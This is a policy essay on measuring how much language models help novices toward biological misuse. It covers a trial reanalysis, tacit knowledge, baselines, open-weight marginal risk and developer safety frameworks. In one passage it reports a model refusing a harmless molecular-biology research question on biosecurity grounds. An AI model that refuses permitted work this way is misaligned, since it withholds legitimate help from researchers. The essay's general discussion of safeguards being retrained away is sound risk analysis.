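The study's observations are more useful than its scores. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech and talk back. Volunteers found it distracting and used written instructions instead. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none, which confused the novices, though an experienced person would have dismissed the instruction at once. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but some participants said reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

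Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy, because most of the control group finished it, which left little room for a model to help. They recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. But Active Site's core tasks were so hard that almost nobody completed them even with a model, so there were too few successes to compare.

### What went wrong with the DNA

The DNA task was the biggest surprise in the Active Site trial, and its results have two possible interpretations. Joining DNA requires careful work by hand, so the low success rates might show that chatbots can't teach practical skill. But participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them, which they could work out on a computer without any manual skill.

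Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues originally recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products. If those records were right, most people failed at the hands-on stage.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed that this was misleading. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, found that many of the people recorded as correct had asked for several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The researchers then checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

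| Stage of the task, model group | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | not separated | 29 |
| Made the correct products | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who started the task, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and four more had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method. About half therefore could not have succeeded, whatever their manual skill. Of the 29 who had made both choices correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. In the original records, the success rate at the same stage had appeared to be 21% (12 of 56).

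The 41% is an upper estimate of how well these novices could do the hands-on work, because it leaves out the 31 people who made a wrong choice. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether those people would have failed at the bench anyway. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and so better at the hands-on work too. If none of the 31 would have succeeded with the right materials, the success rate among all 60 would have been 20%. If they had done as well as the other 29, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12, and the model group's overall success rate for the task would have doubled from 16% to 32%.

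Better advice than novices could get in 2025 might also raise their success rate above 41%. Seventeen people failed despite having the right pieces and method, and some of them may have received poor advice about the work that followed.

The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the result to practical skill alone. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. People with models asked for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. That comparison seems to rest on the records that Rodriguez and colleagues found too generous. Their new counts show how often people with a model went wrong, but don't by themselves show whether people with only search went wrong more or less often.

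This also complicates the contrast between computer work and laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the Active Site result with the 4.16 figure from the trial by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the plain ratio comparable to Active Site's 1.42 is about 3.4, which is still much larger. But the Active Site participants had trouble with a piece of digital analysis, so the gap between the two trials can't be due only to the difference between computer and laboratory work. The models could answer hard multiple-choice questions in virology, yet they often failed when a novice with an untidy list of materials asked what to use.

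### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most in the trial. The models from mid-2025 were also much worse at answering badly written questions, the kind a novice is likely to ask. The researchers therefore think a new trial might find a larger uplift.

This is good evidence that the advice has improved, and getting good advice was a real obstacle in 2025. It is weaker evidence that more novices would finish, because they must still do the hands-on work, and more than half of those who had the right materials in 2025 failed. The result also covers only one part of one task. Even if the improvement doubled the success rate on the DNA task, the main result would not change unless people also succeeded at the other core tasks.

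The DNA task in the trial was also simplified, and the newest models still make mistakes on harder versions. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan this kind of work, found that frontier models can simulate many of the separate operations but do not reliably combine them into a complete, workable plan. The models seldom failed for lack of basic knowledge. A typical failed plan looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed would spot the error. An expert can correct such a plan before starting, but a novice may spend weeks following it.

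Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected only slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, and someone who now thinks bad advice caused much of the failure has reason to expect a bigger rise. The forecasters had also badly overestimated the models the first time, so they may have overcorrected.

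Repeating the trial would be feasible but slow. The METR co-author put the cost of the first one at $1.9 million, and it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Adding another model to a trial that has already recruited its participants is fairly simple, so most of the expense and effort goes into the laboratory and the people.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

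The argument over these results is largely about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A better chatbot will not help a novice much if the work depends mainly on tacit knowledge, but it may help a lot if the work depends mainly on knowledge that is possible to write down but hard to find.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that the barrier is strong. Olvera says that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades and that finding them is not the hard part. Biologists learn more like plumbers or surgeons, by watching an experienced person and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts even to move liquid from one container to another correctly. A written method may say to do something "gently",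 but how gently depends on the material, the equipment and how long the sample has been standing.

Each step needs many small judgements of this kind, and mistakes at one step affect the next. A novice in an improvised laboratory may not notice a mistake, and would then keep failing, possibly for weeks, without knowing why. Olvera accepts that machines could eventually take over some of this skilled work, but today's automated laboratories need experts to set them up for each job, so a novice could not use them.

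Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was a deadly biological agent from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed because they had unknowingly made several technical errors. The case shows that money and scientific training are not enough. It is less clear that the cult lacked tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because some of the errors Olvera lists were misjudgements that a knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out in a sentence. A good enough model might be such an adviser.

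SecureBio makes the opposite case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things, which makes them look like a single large barrier. They distinguish knowledge that an expert could write down but usually doesn't, physical skill, and knowledge shared within a group. They then rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

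| Skill | SecureBio's estimate of the time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a written method in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree with Olvera that expert judgement takes years to develop and is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which training materials cover well and which leave room for some mistakes. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological subjects in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year take part in an international genetic engineering competition.

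Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but nearly all of them had teachers, mentors and a working laboratory, so they are weak evidence about a person who learns alone. The argument depends mostly on the claim that basic skills are enough, which outsiders can't easily check because a detailed defence of it would amount to advice for attackers.

The Active Site trial supports each side on different skills. At first, so few participants could measure liquids accurately that the researchers added an easier pass mark on the second day to let people move on. By the end, about 80% of both groups had met the original standard without a teacher. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues took this as a challenge to the assumption that people must learn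 such skills from a mentor. They called the control group's success much higher than anticipated, although it was close to the 53% in their own planning.

The control group learned these skills partly from videos, which can show movements that are hard to describe in text. A novice with a search engine can therefore already find some of the know-how that specialists call tacit. A text chatbot adds little for such skills, which may be one reason both groups preferred YouTube.

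However, only about one novice in seventeen completed the three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise. The reanalysis shows that some of the difficulty was in choosing materials, which a better model could make easier. But 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed, and more than 80% of each group failed to produce the harmless virus. Virologists, who presumably have more tacit knowledge than anyone else in the forecasting survey, expected 30% of the control group to finish, but only 6.6% did. This suggests that experts can underestimate how hard their work is for beginners.

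## What should a model be compared with?

Most of the controlled trials compared a model with the internet alone. Researchers could have chosen other comparisons, and the choice can change the result as much as a better model would. Suppose 30% of novices succeed at a task with a new model, 10% with a search engine that contains no AI, 25% with an open-weight model, and 28% with the developer's own model from last year.

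| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Gain | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | about 60 |
| Open-weight model | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 1.2 | about 1,250 |
| Last year's model | 28% | 30% | 2 points | 1.07 | about 8,100 |

All three gains are correct. AI has added 20 points over internet search alone, an attacker would lose 5 points if they had to use the free model instead, and the developer's latest release has added 2 points.

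The last column shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect the gain over search, but would miss the gain over the open-weight model about nine times in ten. So when the baseline is another good model, the most likely result is "no significant uplift", even if the new model helps more.

### Small gains that add up

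Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time using internet search. A developer then releases ten models in a row, and each raises the success rate by two points over the one before. The first takes it from 10% to 12%, and the tenth takes it from 28% to 30%. The developer can truthfully report a gain of two points for each model. It never reports the total gain of 20 points over search, because it compares each model only with the one before. If it had promised new protections for any model that raised the rate by ten points over its predecessor, it would never have to introduce them.

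Trials wouldn't reveal the pattern either. With 100 people in each group, a two-point gain has a 6% or 7% chance of producing a significant result, barely higher than if there were no gain.

Developers judge new models by comparing them with earlier ones, as Anthropic did when it judged Claude Opus 5.5 against Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable if the judgement about the earlier model was sound and the developer notices gradual improvement across models. A developer that compares each model with the last can also keep one baseline the same in every trial, which makes gradual improvement harder to miss.

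### Marginal risk and open models

The question of baselines is most contentious for open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging these models by their marginal risk. They define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models, whose developers keep control of them, or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

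1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk that releasing the model would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An uplift trial can help with the second and fourth steps, because its control group shows what people can do already, but it can't help assess defences, which may matter as much. For example, if a model makes software flaws much easier to find and defenders use it to find and fix them first, the uplift is large but the extra risk may be small. Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searching for software flaws as a case where experience with earlier technology suggests a low marginal risk. Defences against a biological attack probably take longer to put in place, so a smaller uplift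 could be more worrying.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought this explained much of the disagreement about open models, because researchers were answering different parts of the question under different assumptions. Some of the 25 authors worked at organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

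The framework is useful but easy to misapply. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, which does not mean that the risk is low.

Comparing an open model with a closed one of equal ability can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can't withdraw an open model after release, doesn't see how people use it, and can't stop them from retraining it to remove its safeguards. An open model that scores the same as a closed one may therefore add considerable risk. The framework's steps on defences can account for this, but a comparison of test scores alone cannot.

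It is harder to decide when to make the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards, which later retraining can weaken further. The framework proposes setting triggers for repeating the comparison. This would give governments and other developers better warning, but it wouldn't allow anyone to recall the model. The framework also criticizes most evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this.

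Open releases also change the baseline permanently. In the invented example, the open-weight model takes novices to 25%, so the next open model would look almost harmless if it took them to 30%. Comparing each release only with the previous one would miss the total increase, just as it would for a single developer's models.

### How far behind were open-weight models in 2026?

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on general tests in September 2026, but the gap could disappear on a particular question. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it ranked ahead of the other leading open-weight models.

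Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, gave four of the top open-weight models on that index a harmless research question about a laboratory method. The models could search the web and read papers, and Quick, a specialist in the subject, graded the reports. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

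The two scores of 85% came from open-weight models on their maximum effort setting, whereas Opus 5 ran on "high". On "high", the open-weight models scored between 60% and 75%, so none beat Opus 5. One question and one grader can't establish how far behind open-weight models are, and this question did not test help with an attack. But the result shows that a user whom a closed model turns away may get an equally good answer elsewhere. DeepSeek's best report cost $0.05, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

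A gap in index points does not convert directly into months, but the length of the lag matters because it determines how long last year's closed model remains a separate baseline from open-weight models. If open-weight models trail by a year, novices can now achieve with a free model roughly the 28% they achieved with last year's closed model.

### Search engines now write answers

"Only the internet" used to describe a control group fairly clearly. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI could keep that group from using AI by forbidding chatbots and watching screens. Search engines have since begun to show AI-written answers alongside their results, so people can use a language model without opening a chatbot.

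Hong and colleagues had to give Active Site's control group internet access without AI. They used firewalls on the network and on the laptops and phones they supplied, and they forbade participants to study the tasks at home. Even so, a few people in the control group admitted using AI tools. Firewalls also can't filter out chatbot-generated text published on ordinary web pages.

Leaving the AI summaries on would have changed what the trial measured. If they raised the control group's success rate in the invented example from 10% to 18%, the new model's measured gain would fall from 20 percentage points to 12, although the model would be just as dangerous.

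Many real attackers no longer resemble a control group without access to AI. Somebody planning an attack might avoid chatbots for fear that the company keeps records, but search companies can keep records too, and an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer sends nothing to its developer. An attacker whose computer can run such a model seems to have little reason to use only a search engine without AI.

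The group is still useful because it shows how much AI has added in total, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on defences. A company deciding whether to release one more model also needs to know what attackers can already get.

A group working without AI in 2026 can't reproduce the conditions of a few years earlier. Its members have access to newer papers and videos, which should help them. But people used to asking chatbots may have become worse at searching, which would lower their scores and make the model look more useful. Active Site had even trained its control group to use language models.

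### What the safety frameworks use as a baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold, called High, for how much a model helps people make known biological or chemical weapons. It measures that help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this is effectively a baseline without chatbots.

The words "unlimited access" could make the test harder to meet. A novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 could search for months, so on a strict reading a model that only saves time might not count. OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example date when deciding which dangers to track, but there it asks whether the same kind of attacker could already have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI. Under that test, making an attack much cheaper could count as something new.

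OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for only some risks. It measures a model's help with AI research against its own researchers' 2024 baseline. Its High threshold for hacking has no date and refers instead to removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger attacks.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. Its second tier for biological and chemical risks keeps the 2021 baseline. Its first tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date. As search engines add AI, a model could offer little beyond today's search but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021, and so seem to fit both tiers.

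The 2021 baseline may not last. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers the abilities and protections of other public models when deciding whether to release a model with dangerous abilities. It also considers the model's own protections, how widely it will be available and past incidents. If the other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the danger as "meaningful uplift" that leads to additional expected harm, a phrase that doesn't specify what the attacker had before.

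Anthropic's former ASL-3 threshold used the phrase "significantly help" without giving a date for the comparison, though the company's 2025 trials used the internet alone as the baseline. Anthropic published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may improve a policy, but a dated baseline would help outsiders tell whether a new decision reflects a more dangerous model or a different comparison.

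### Fixed or moving?

If every developer measures from a fixed baseline, such as 2021, small improvements will add up and eventually cross the threshold, whoever made them. A fixed baseline also stops a company from citing its rivals' carelessness as a reason to be less careful itself.

With a moving baseline, two companies can each justify a release by pointing to the other. Suppose both have a model that raises novices' success rate to 30%, and neither has strong protections. Each can correctly claim that its model adds almost nothing while the other's is available. If both withdrew or protected their models, the rate would fall to 25% with the open-weight model, or 10% without it.

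There is also a good case for a moving baseline. Withholding a model does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally good one, but it hinders researchers and other legitimate users. A fixed baseline becomes less informative over time. Once every new model far exceeds the tools of 2021, comparison with those tools no longer distinguishes a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against, because nobody can recruit a control group with the search engines and habits of 2021.

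OpenAI's policy combines the two approaches. The company uses the fixed baseline to classify a model, but may lower the required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

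These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely but don't rule it out. OpenAI can easily be more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards, so the real limit is its promise not to increase the overall risk. OpenAI would judge whether it is keeping that promise by its own estimate of a difference that would take thousands of participants to measure, as the invented example shows.

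A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a kind of model is dangerous, and a moving one for estimating what withholding or protecting a particular model would achieve. A trial could make both comparisons with three groups, one using search without AI, one using the best open-weight model and one using the new model. Such a trial would usually be too small to measure the difference between the last two groups.

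### Safeguards on or off

Researchers also have to choose whether to give the model group the public version of the model, with its refusals and filters, or a version that answers dangerous questions.

| Trial | Safeguards in the model group |
|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | On |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Off for experts, on for students |
| Zhang and colleagues | On |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Classifiers off |
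| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Off |

With safeguards on, a trial estimates how much the model helps someone who uses the public version and can't get past the safeguards. Turning them off lets the trial estimate how much the model could help if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model.

Active Site's setup falls between the two. Classifiers are separate programs that screen questions and answers, so switching them off does not necessarily remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. The tasks were harmless, so that tendency probably mattered less than it would have in a trial about planning an attack.

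Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has been to test models for dangerous abilities using a version that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. If it plans to release a model's weights, the tests may also need to include retraining, because outsiders could retrain the model themselves. This is the right approach for deciding how strong the protections should be, because testing only the protected version would make a dangerous model look safe if its protections happened to work during the trial.

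The version with safeguards matters when deciding whether a release increases the risk. Suppose novices in the invented example reach 30% using the new model with its safeguards off, but only 15% with them on. That is better than the 10% they reach with search, but an attacker would do better with the open-weight model, at 25%. Releasing the new model with safeguards would add little risk unless somebody got past them, and even then the gain over the open-weight model would be five percentage points.

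The value of those safeguards therefore depends on how far the closed model is ahead of open-weight models. If it is well ahead of all of them, the safeguards deny attackers a real advantage, but only until an open-weight model catches up. In the meantime, governments and companies can strengthen other defences, such as checks on who buys laboratory materials.

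## If every fact is public, can combining the facts be a new capability?

Language models learn from text that other people have already written, so some sceptics doubt that a model can give an attacker anything new. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. *Biosecurity and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the same argument. Written out in full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

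1. Every fact that a model can give an attacker is already public.
2. Anyone able to act on those facts could have found them without the model.
3. So a model adds convenience and nothing else.

*Biosecurity and AI* responds to this argument by citing the success of chatbots. But people also pay for convenience, so that success doesn't settle the matter. Refuting the argument requires showing that one of its premises is false.

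### Diagnosing a failure is not looking up a fact

The claim that every fact is public holds up well for textbook questions, such as what a piece of equipment does, but badly when someone has tried a task, got a poor result and wants to know why. No published page explains that particular attempt. A manual may list a dozen common causes, but the person still has to work out which one applies, using details that only they have seen. Similarly, nearly every disease that a family doctor diagnoses is in a textbook, but a patient who owns the textbook can't reliably diagnose himself.

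Safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a significant obstacle for terrorist groups, according to Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio researcher quoted by Time who also worked on the trial by Zhang and colleagues. *Biosecurity and AI* predicts that future models could watch someone's laboratory work through a camera and coach them through each step. Novices in the Los Alamos and Active Site trials got much less help than this.

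Some evidence from computer-based tasks suggests that models help people by correcting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read participants' notes without telling it who had used AI. Notes written with AI were 37.2 percentage points more likely to show the correction of a major error, while independent research and independent explanation did not become significantly more common. The researchers concluded that error correction might explain the gains better than gathering information or explaining it. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 66.5 points, and longer notes leave more room for visible corrections. But only 12% of participants rated spotting errors as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explaining concepts and 25% for finding information.

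A sceptic can reply, correctly, that a diagnosis still uses only public facts, because the model applies the published list of causes to the details that the user typed in. The sceptic could then widen the premise to say that everything a model tells an attacker either is public or follows from something public. But conclusions that follow from public facts can be very hard to reach. The prime factors of a large number follow from school arithmetic, yet some modern encryption is secure only because nobody can work them out in a reasonable time. The widened premise avoids counterexamples because it no longer implies anything about what a particular person could have worked out. The convenience argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that anyone able to act on the facts could have found them.

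### Undiscovered public knowledge

To find something on the internet, a person has to know what to ask, which source to trust and how the pieces fit together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that whole professions can fail at this. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for useful conclusions that nobody has drawn because nobody has put together the published articles they follow from.

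Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe how a connection between published facts can go unnoticed. One group of articles establishes that A affects B, and another that B affects C. Anyone who read both groups would suspect that A affects C, but researchers specialise, and the people who write about A may never read about C. Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that did not cite each other and that other authors had not cited together. He could check whether anyone had published the connection, though not whether a scientist had privately thought of it.

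Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. One link was that fish oil can make blood less thick, and some patients have abnormally thick blood. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1988, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. They concluded that the supplements may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms, as Swanson noted in a 1989 letter.

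The case is a counterexample to the claim that anyone able to act on the facts could have found them. Any doctor treating Raynaud's could have recommended fish oil, but the reason to do so was in journals that these doctors had no occasion to read. They could have found it in principle, since nothing barred them from the library, but only in the sense that a novice could learn all of virology. That possibility tells us very little about what a novice with a search engine will do.

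Swanson and Smalheiser thought the problem would grow because the number of possible combinations increases faster than the number of articles. Doubling the number of specialties from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. The medical database they used held 8 million records in 1996, which makes about 32 trillion pairs. Most of those pairs are meaningless, and the difficulty is finding the few that aren't.

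In another of the seven examples they described, Swanson found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than twelve research groups later reported results that supported the connection. But the people who made these discoveries also chose the examples, so seven successes don't tell us how many promising combinations led nowhere. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish-oil discovery with computer-based searches. This shows that a method can find the connection, but they already knew it existed. Swanson did not claim to have proved anything by combining articles. He produced a hypothesis, which doctors had to test on patients.

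The example differs from most uplift trials because no one had connected fish oil and Raynaud's in print, whereas a novice in a trial usually needs something that specialists worked out long ago. Combining published facts can therefore produce new knowledge as well as give more people access to old knowledge, and the boundary between the two is less sharp than OpenAI's distinction between access and novelty suggests. For an attack based on known methods, the novice only has to find what others have already combined. That is easier, but the novice faces the same three obstacles of asking, trusting and fitting together, with much less background than Swanson's doctors had.

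Models may help most with knowledge that experts have and novices don't know how to ask for. There is less reason to think that the models in the trials were good at Swanson's kind of discovery. In Esvelt's small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reveal an undisclosed danger to biologists who had not already thought of it. Swanson and Smalheiser's software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and a person then judged whether they pointed to a meaningful connection. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that this takes a high level of subject expertise. Language models can now do some of the reading that their software could not, but somebody still has to decide whether a proposed connection is sensible.

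### Maisy and the safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows an example from a 1999 paper by Carlson. Maisy wants to open a safe and has everything she needs except knowledge of the combination. She can turn the dial to any number, including the right one, so in a weak sense she can open the safe. In the more natural sense she can't, because she doesn't know which number to dial.

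Schwarz calls the weak sense effective ability and the strong sense transparent ability. A person has the effective ability to do something if some choice open to them would bring it about. Transparent ability also requires knowing which choice that is. He writes that Maisy lacks "neither skill nor opportunity, but plain old information".

The convenience argument works only if effective ability is enough. A novice in a stocked laboratory could pick the right materials in the same sense that Maisy could dial the right number. In the Active Site trial, about half of the participants who had a model and started the DNA task chose the wrong materials or the wrong method, although nothing prevented them from choosing the right ones.

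The safe example still applies when the facts are public. If someone printed the combination in a book in a public library, on a page that doesn't explain what the number is for, Maisy would hardly be better off.

The problem of which source to trust resembles another of Schwarz's cases. Dotty is in a room with one unlocked door, which she wrongly believes is locked. Schwarz thinks she can still leave, because she would know what to do if someone told her that leaving was possible. Now suppose the room has three doors, only one is unlocked, and trying a locked one sets off an alarm and locks the good one too. Dotty can leave this second room only by luck. Telling her which door to use would give her an ability she did not have, whereas in the first room, telling her that escape is possible corrects a false belief. A novice who finds three plausible methods online, and has the materials to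 try only one, is in much the same position as Dotty in the second room.

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes instead that someone can do something if some "practically available" action would succeed if they tried it. On this account, the question is whether dialling 448-961-5237 is practically available to someone with no reason to prefer it to any other number. The philosopher G. E. Moore's older view was that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. Schwarz objects that Maisy might hit on the right number by luck at her first attempt, and we still wouldn't say that she had been able to open the safe. Uplift trials partly avoid this problem by comparing success rates across many people, because luck should be about equally common in both groups.

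### Does the ability belong to the person?

Maisy can open a safe while she has a slip of paper with the combination on it, but not if someone takes the slip away before she has memorised the number. The ability seems to belong to Maisy and the slip together, and by the same reasoning an attacker's ability may belong to the attacker and the model together.

Schwarz's discussion of piano playing suggests that there is no single right answer. Charley is a skilled pianist on an Arctic expedition with no piano. We might say that he can play, because he has the skill, or that he can't, because he has no instrument. The same goes for a pianist with a broken arm. We might even say that someone who has never had a lesson can play, if we mean that they could learn. Each of these statements can be true, depending on which facts we hold fixed.

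An uplift trial makes this choice by letting participants in the model group keep the model throughout, so the researchers measure what a person can do with it. This is the right choice for judging a threat, because an attacker will presumably have the model during the attack. Testing what people can still do after losing the model would also be useful, for designing safeguards. A developer can close the account of someone who relies on its model for each step, but it can't take back what the person has learned or a copy of an open-weight model on the person's own computer.

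A person's own ability still matters when they have a language model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and this link was about as strong with a model (odds ratio 1.84) as without one (1.95). The interval for the model group ran from 0.94 to 3.62, so the result is also consistent with no link in that group. If the model had supplied all the missing ability, the link would have been weaker.

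Someone's capability can also include help from other people. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, reports that individual experts scored 22% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments in their own specialties, while teams of experts scored about 40% and the best models about 45%. If even specialists gain this much from pooling what they know, combining knowledge increases what they can do. A group planning an attack could once get the same benefit only by recruiting a specialist, who might refuse or report them. A model adds much less for a group that already has the right specialists.

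### What the sceptics can still say

None of this shows that models make attacks more likely. In their review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and twelve colleagues argue that getting information is only an early step, and that an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, produce a living organism, test it and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they found no study that measured how better access to information affects the later steps.

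This claim is different from the one about convenience. A sceptic who says information is not the bottleneck can accept that a model gives people a new ability but deny that lacking it is what stops them. Suppose Maisy's safe has a keyhole as well as a dial. Telling her the number doesn't help if she has no key, but the number is all that someone with the key needs. So whether information is the bottleneck varies from person to person.

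People also need information after the early stages of a project. Someone who picks the wrong materials midway, as many of the Active Site novices did, lacks information just as much as someone who is still reading about the subject. Peppin and colleagues are right that a good answer on paper doesn't produce anything in a laboratory, but information and execution were less separate in the trial than they suggest.

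Their evidence is also old. The review covers four studies of models from 2023 and early 2024. One had no control group using only the internet, and Anthropic's study of Claude 3 reported "minor uplift" without fully describing its methods. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of the time and wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. The final version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* appeared in June 2025 with the same conclusion, a month after Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4. Several of the writers worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models and so have an interest in the subject.

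*How to solve AI biosecurity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025, when it judged that its models were approaching a high level of biological risk. The earlier assessment could still have been right, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 and the later judgement was about a newer model. But people should stop citing the 2024 review as evidence about current models.

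The sceptics' other strong reply is that a fluent combination of facts can be wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argues in *Bio hazards* that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may lack the basic knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. A novice whose search turns up nothing useful at least knows they don't have an answer, while a novice given a confident wrong answer does not.

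The paradox is real, but it doesn't always hold, because people can often check a result that they could not have produced. Maisy can't work out the combination, but she can see whether the door opens. A mistake therefore matters less when she can test the result quickly and cheaply. Suppose that a model gives her ten digits and exactly one is wrong. The mistake could be in any of ten places, and each has nine other possible digits, so she has 90 numbers left to try. At ten seconds each, that takes at most 15 minutes. If each attempt took two weeks, it could take almost three and a half years.

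This may be one reason why help with computer tasks transfers more easily than help with laboratory work. A program usually fails within seconds, often with an error message that shows where, while a biological experiment may take days to fail and give few clues as to why. Hong and colleagues made the DNA task somewhat easier by letting participants submit their products for checking every day and get results within 24 hours. Someone working alone in an improvised laboratory might have no such service and would have to rely on the model or their own judgement.

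### If a model only saves time, search should catch up

Trials can test the convenience argument. If a model only saves time, people without it should do as well as people with it once they have enough time. If they stop improving well below that level, the model has given its users help that extra searching did not.

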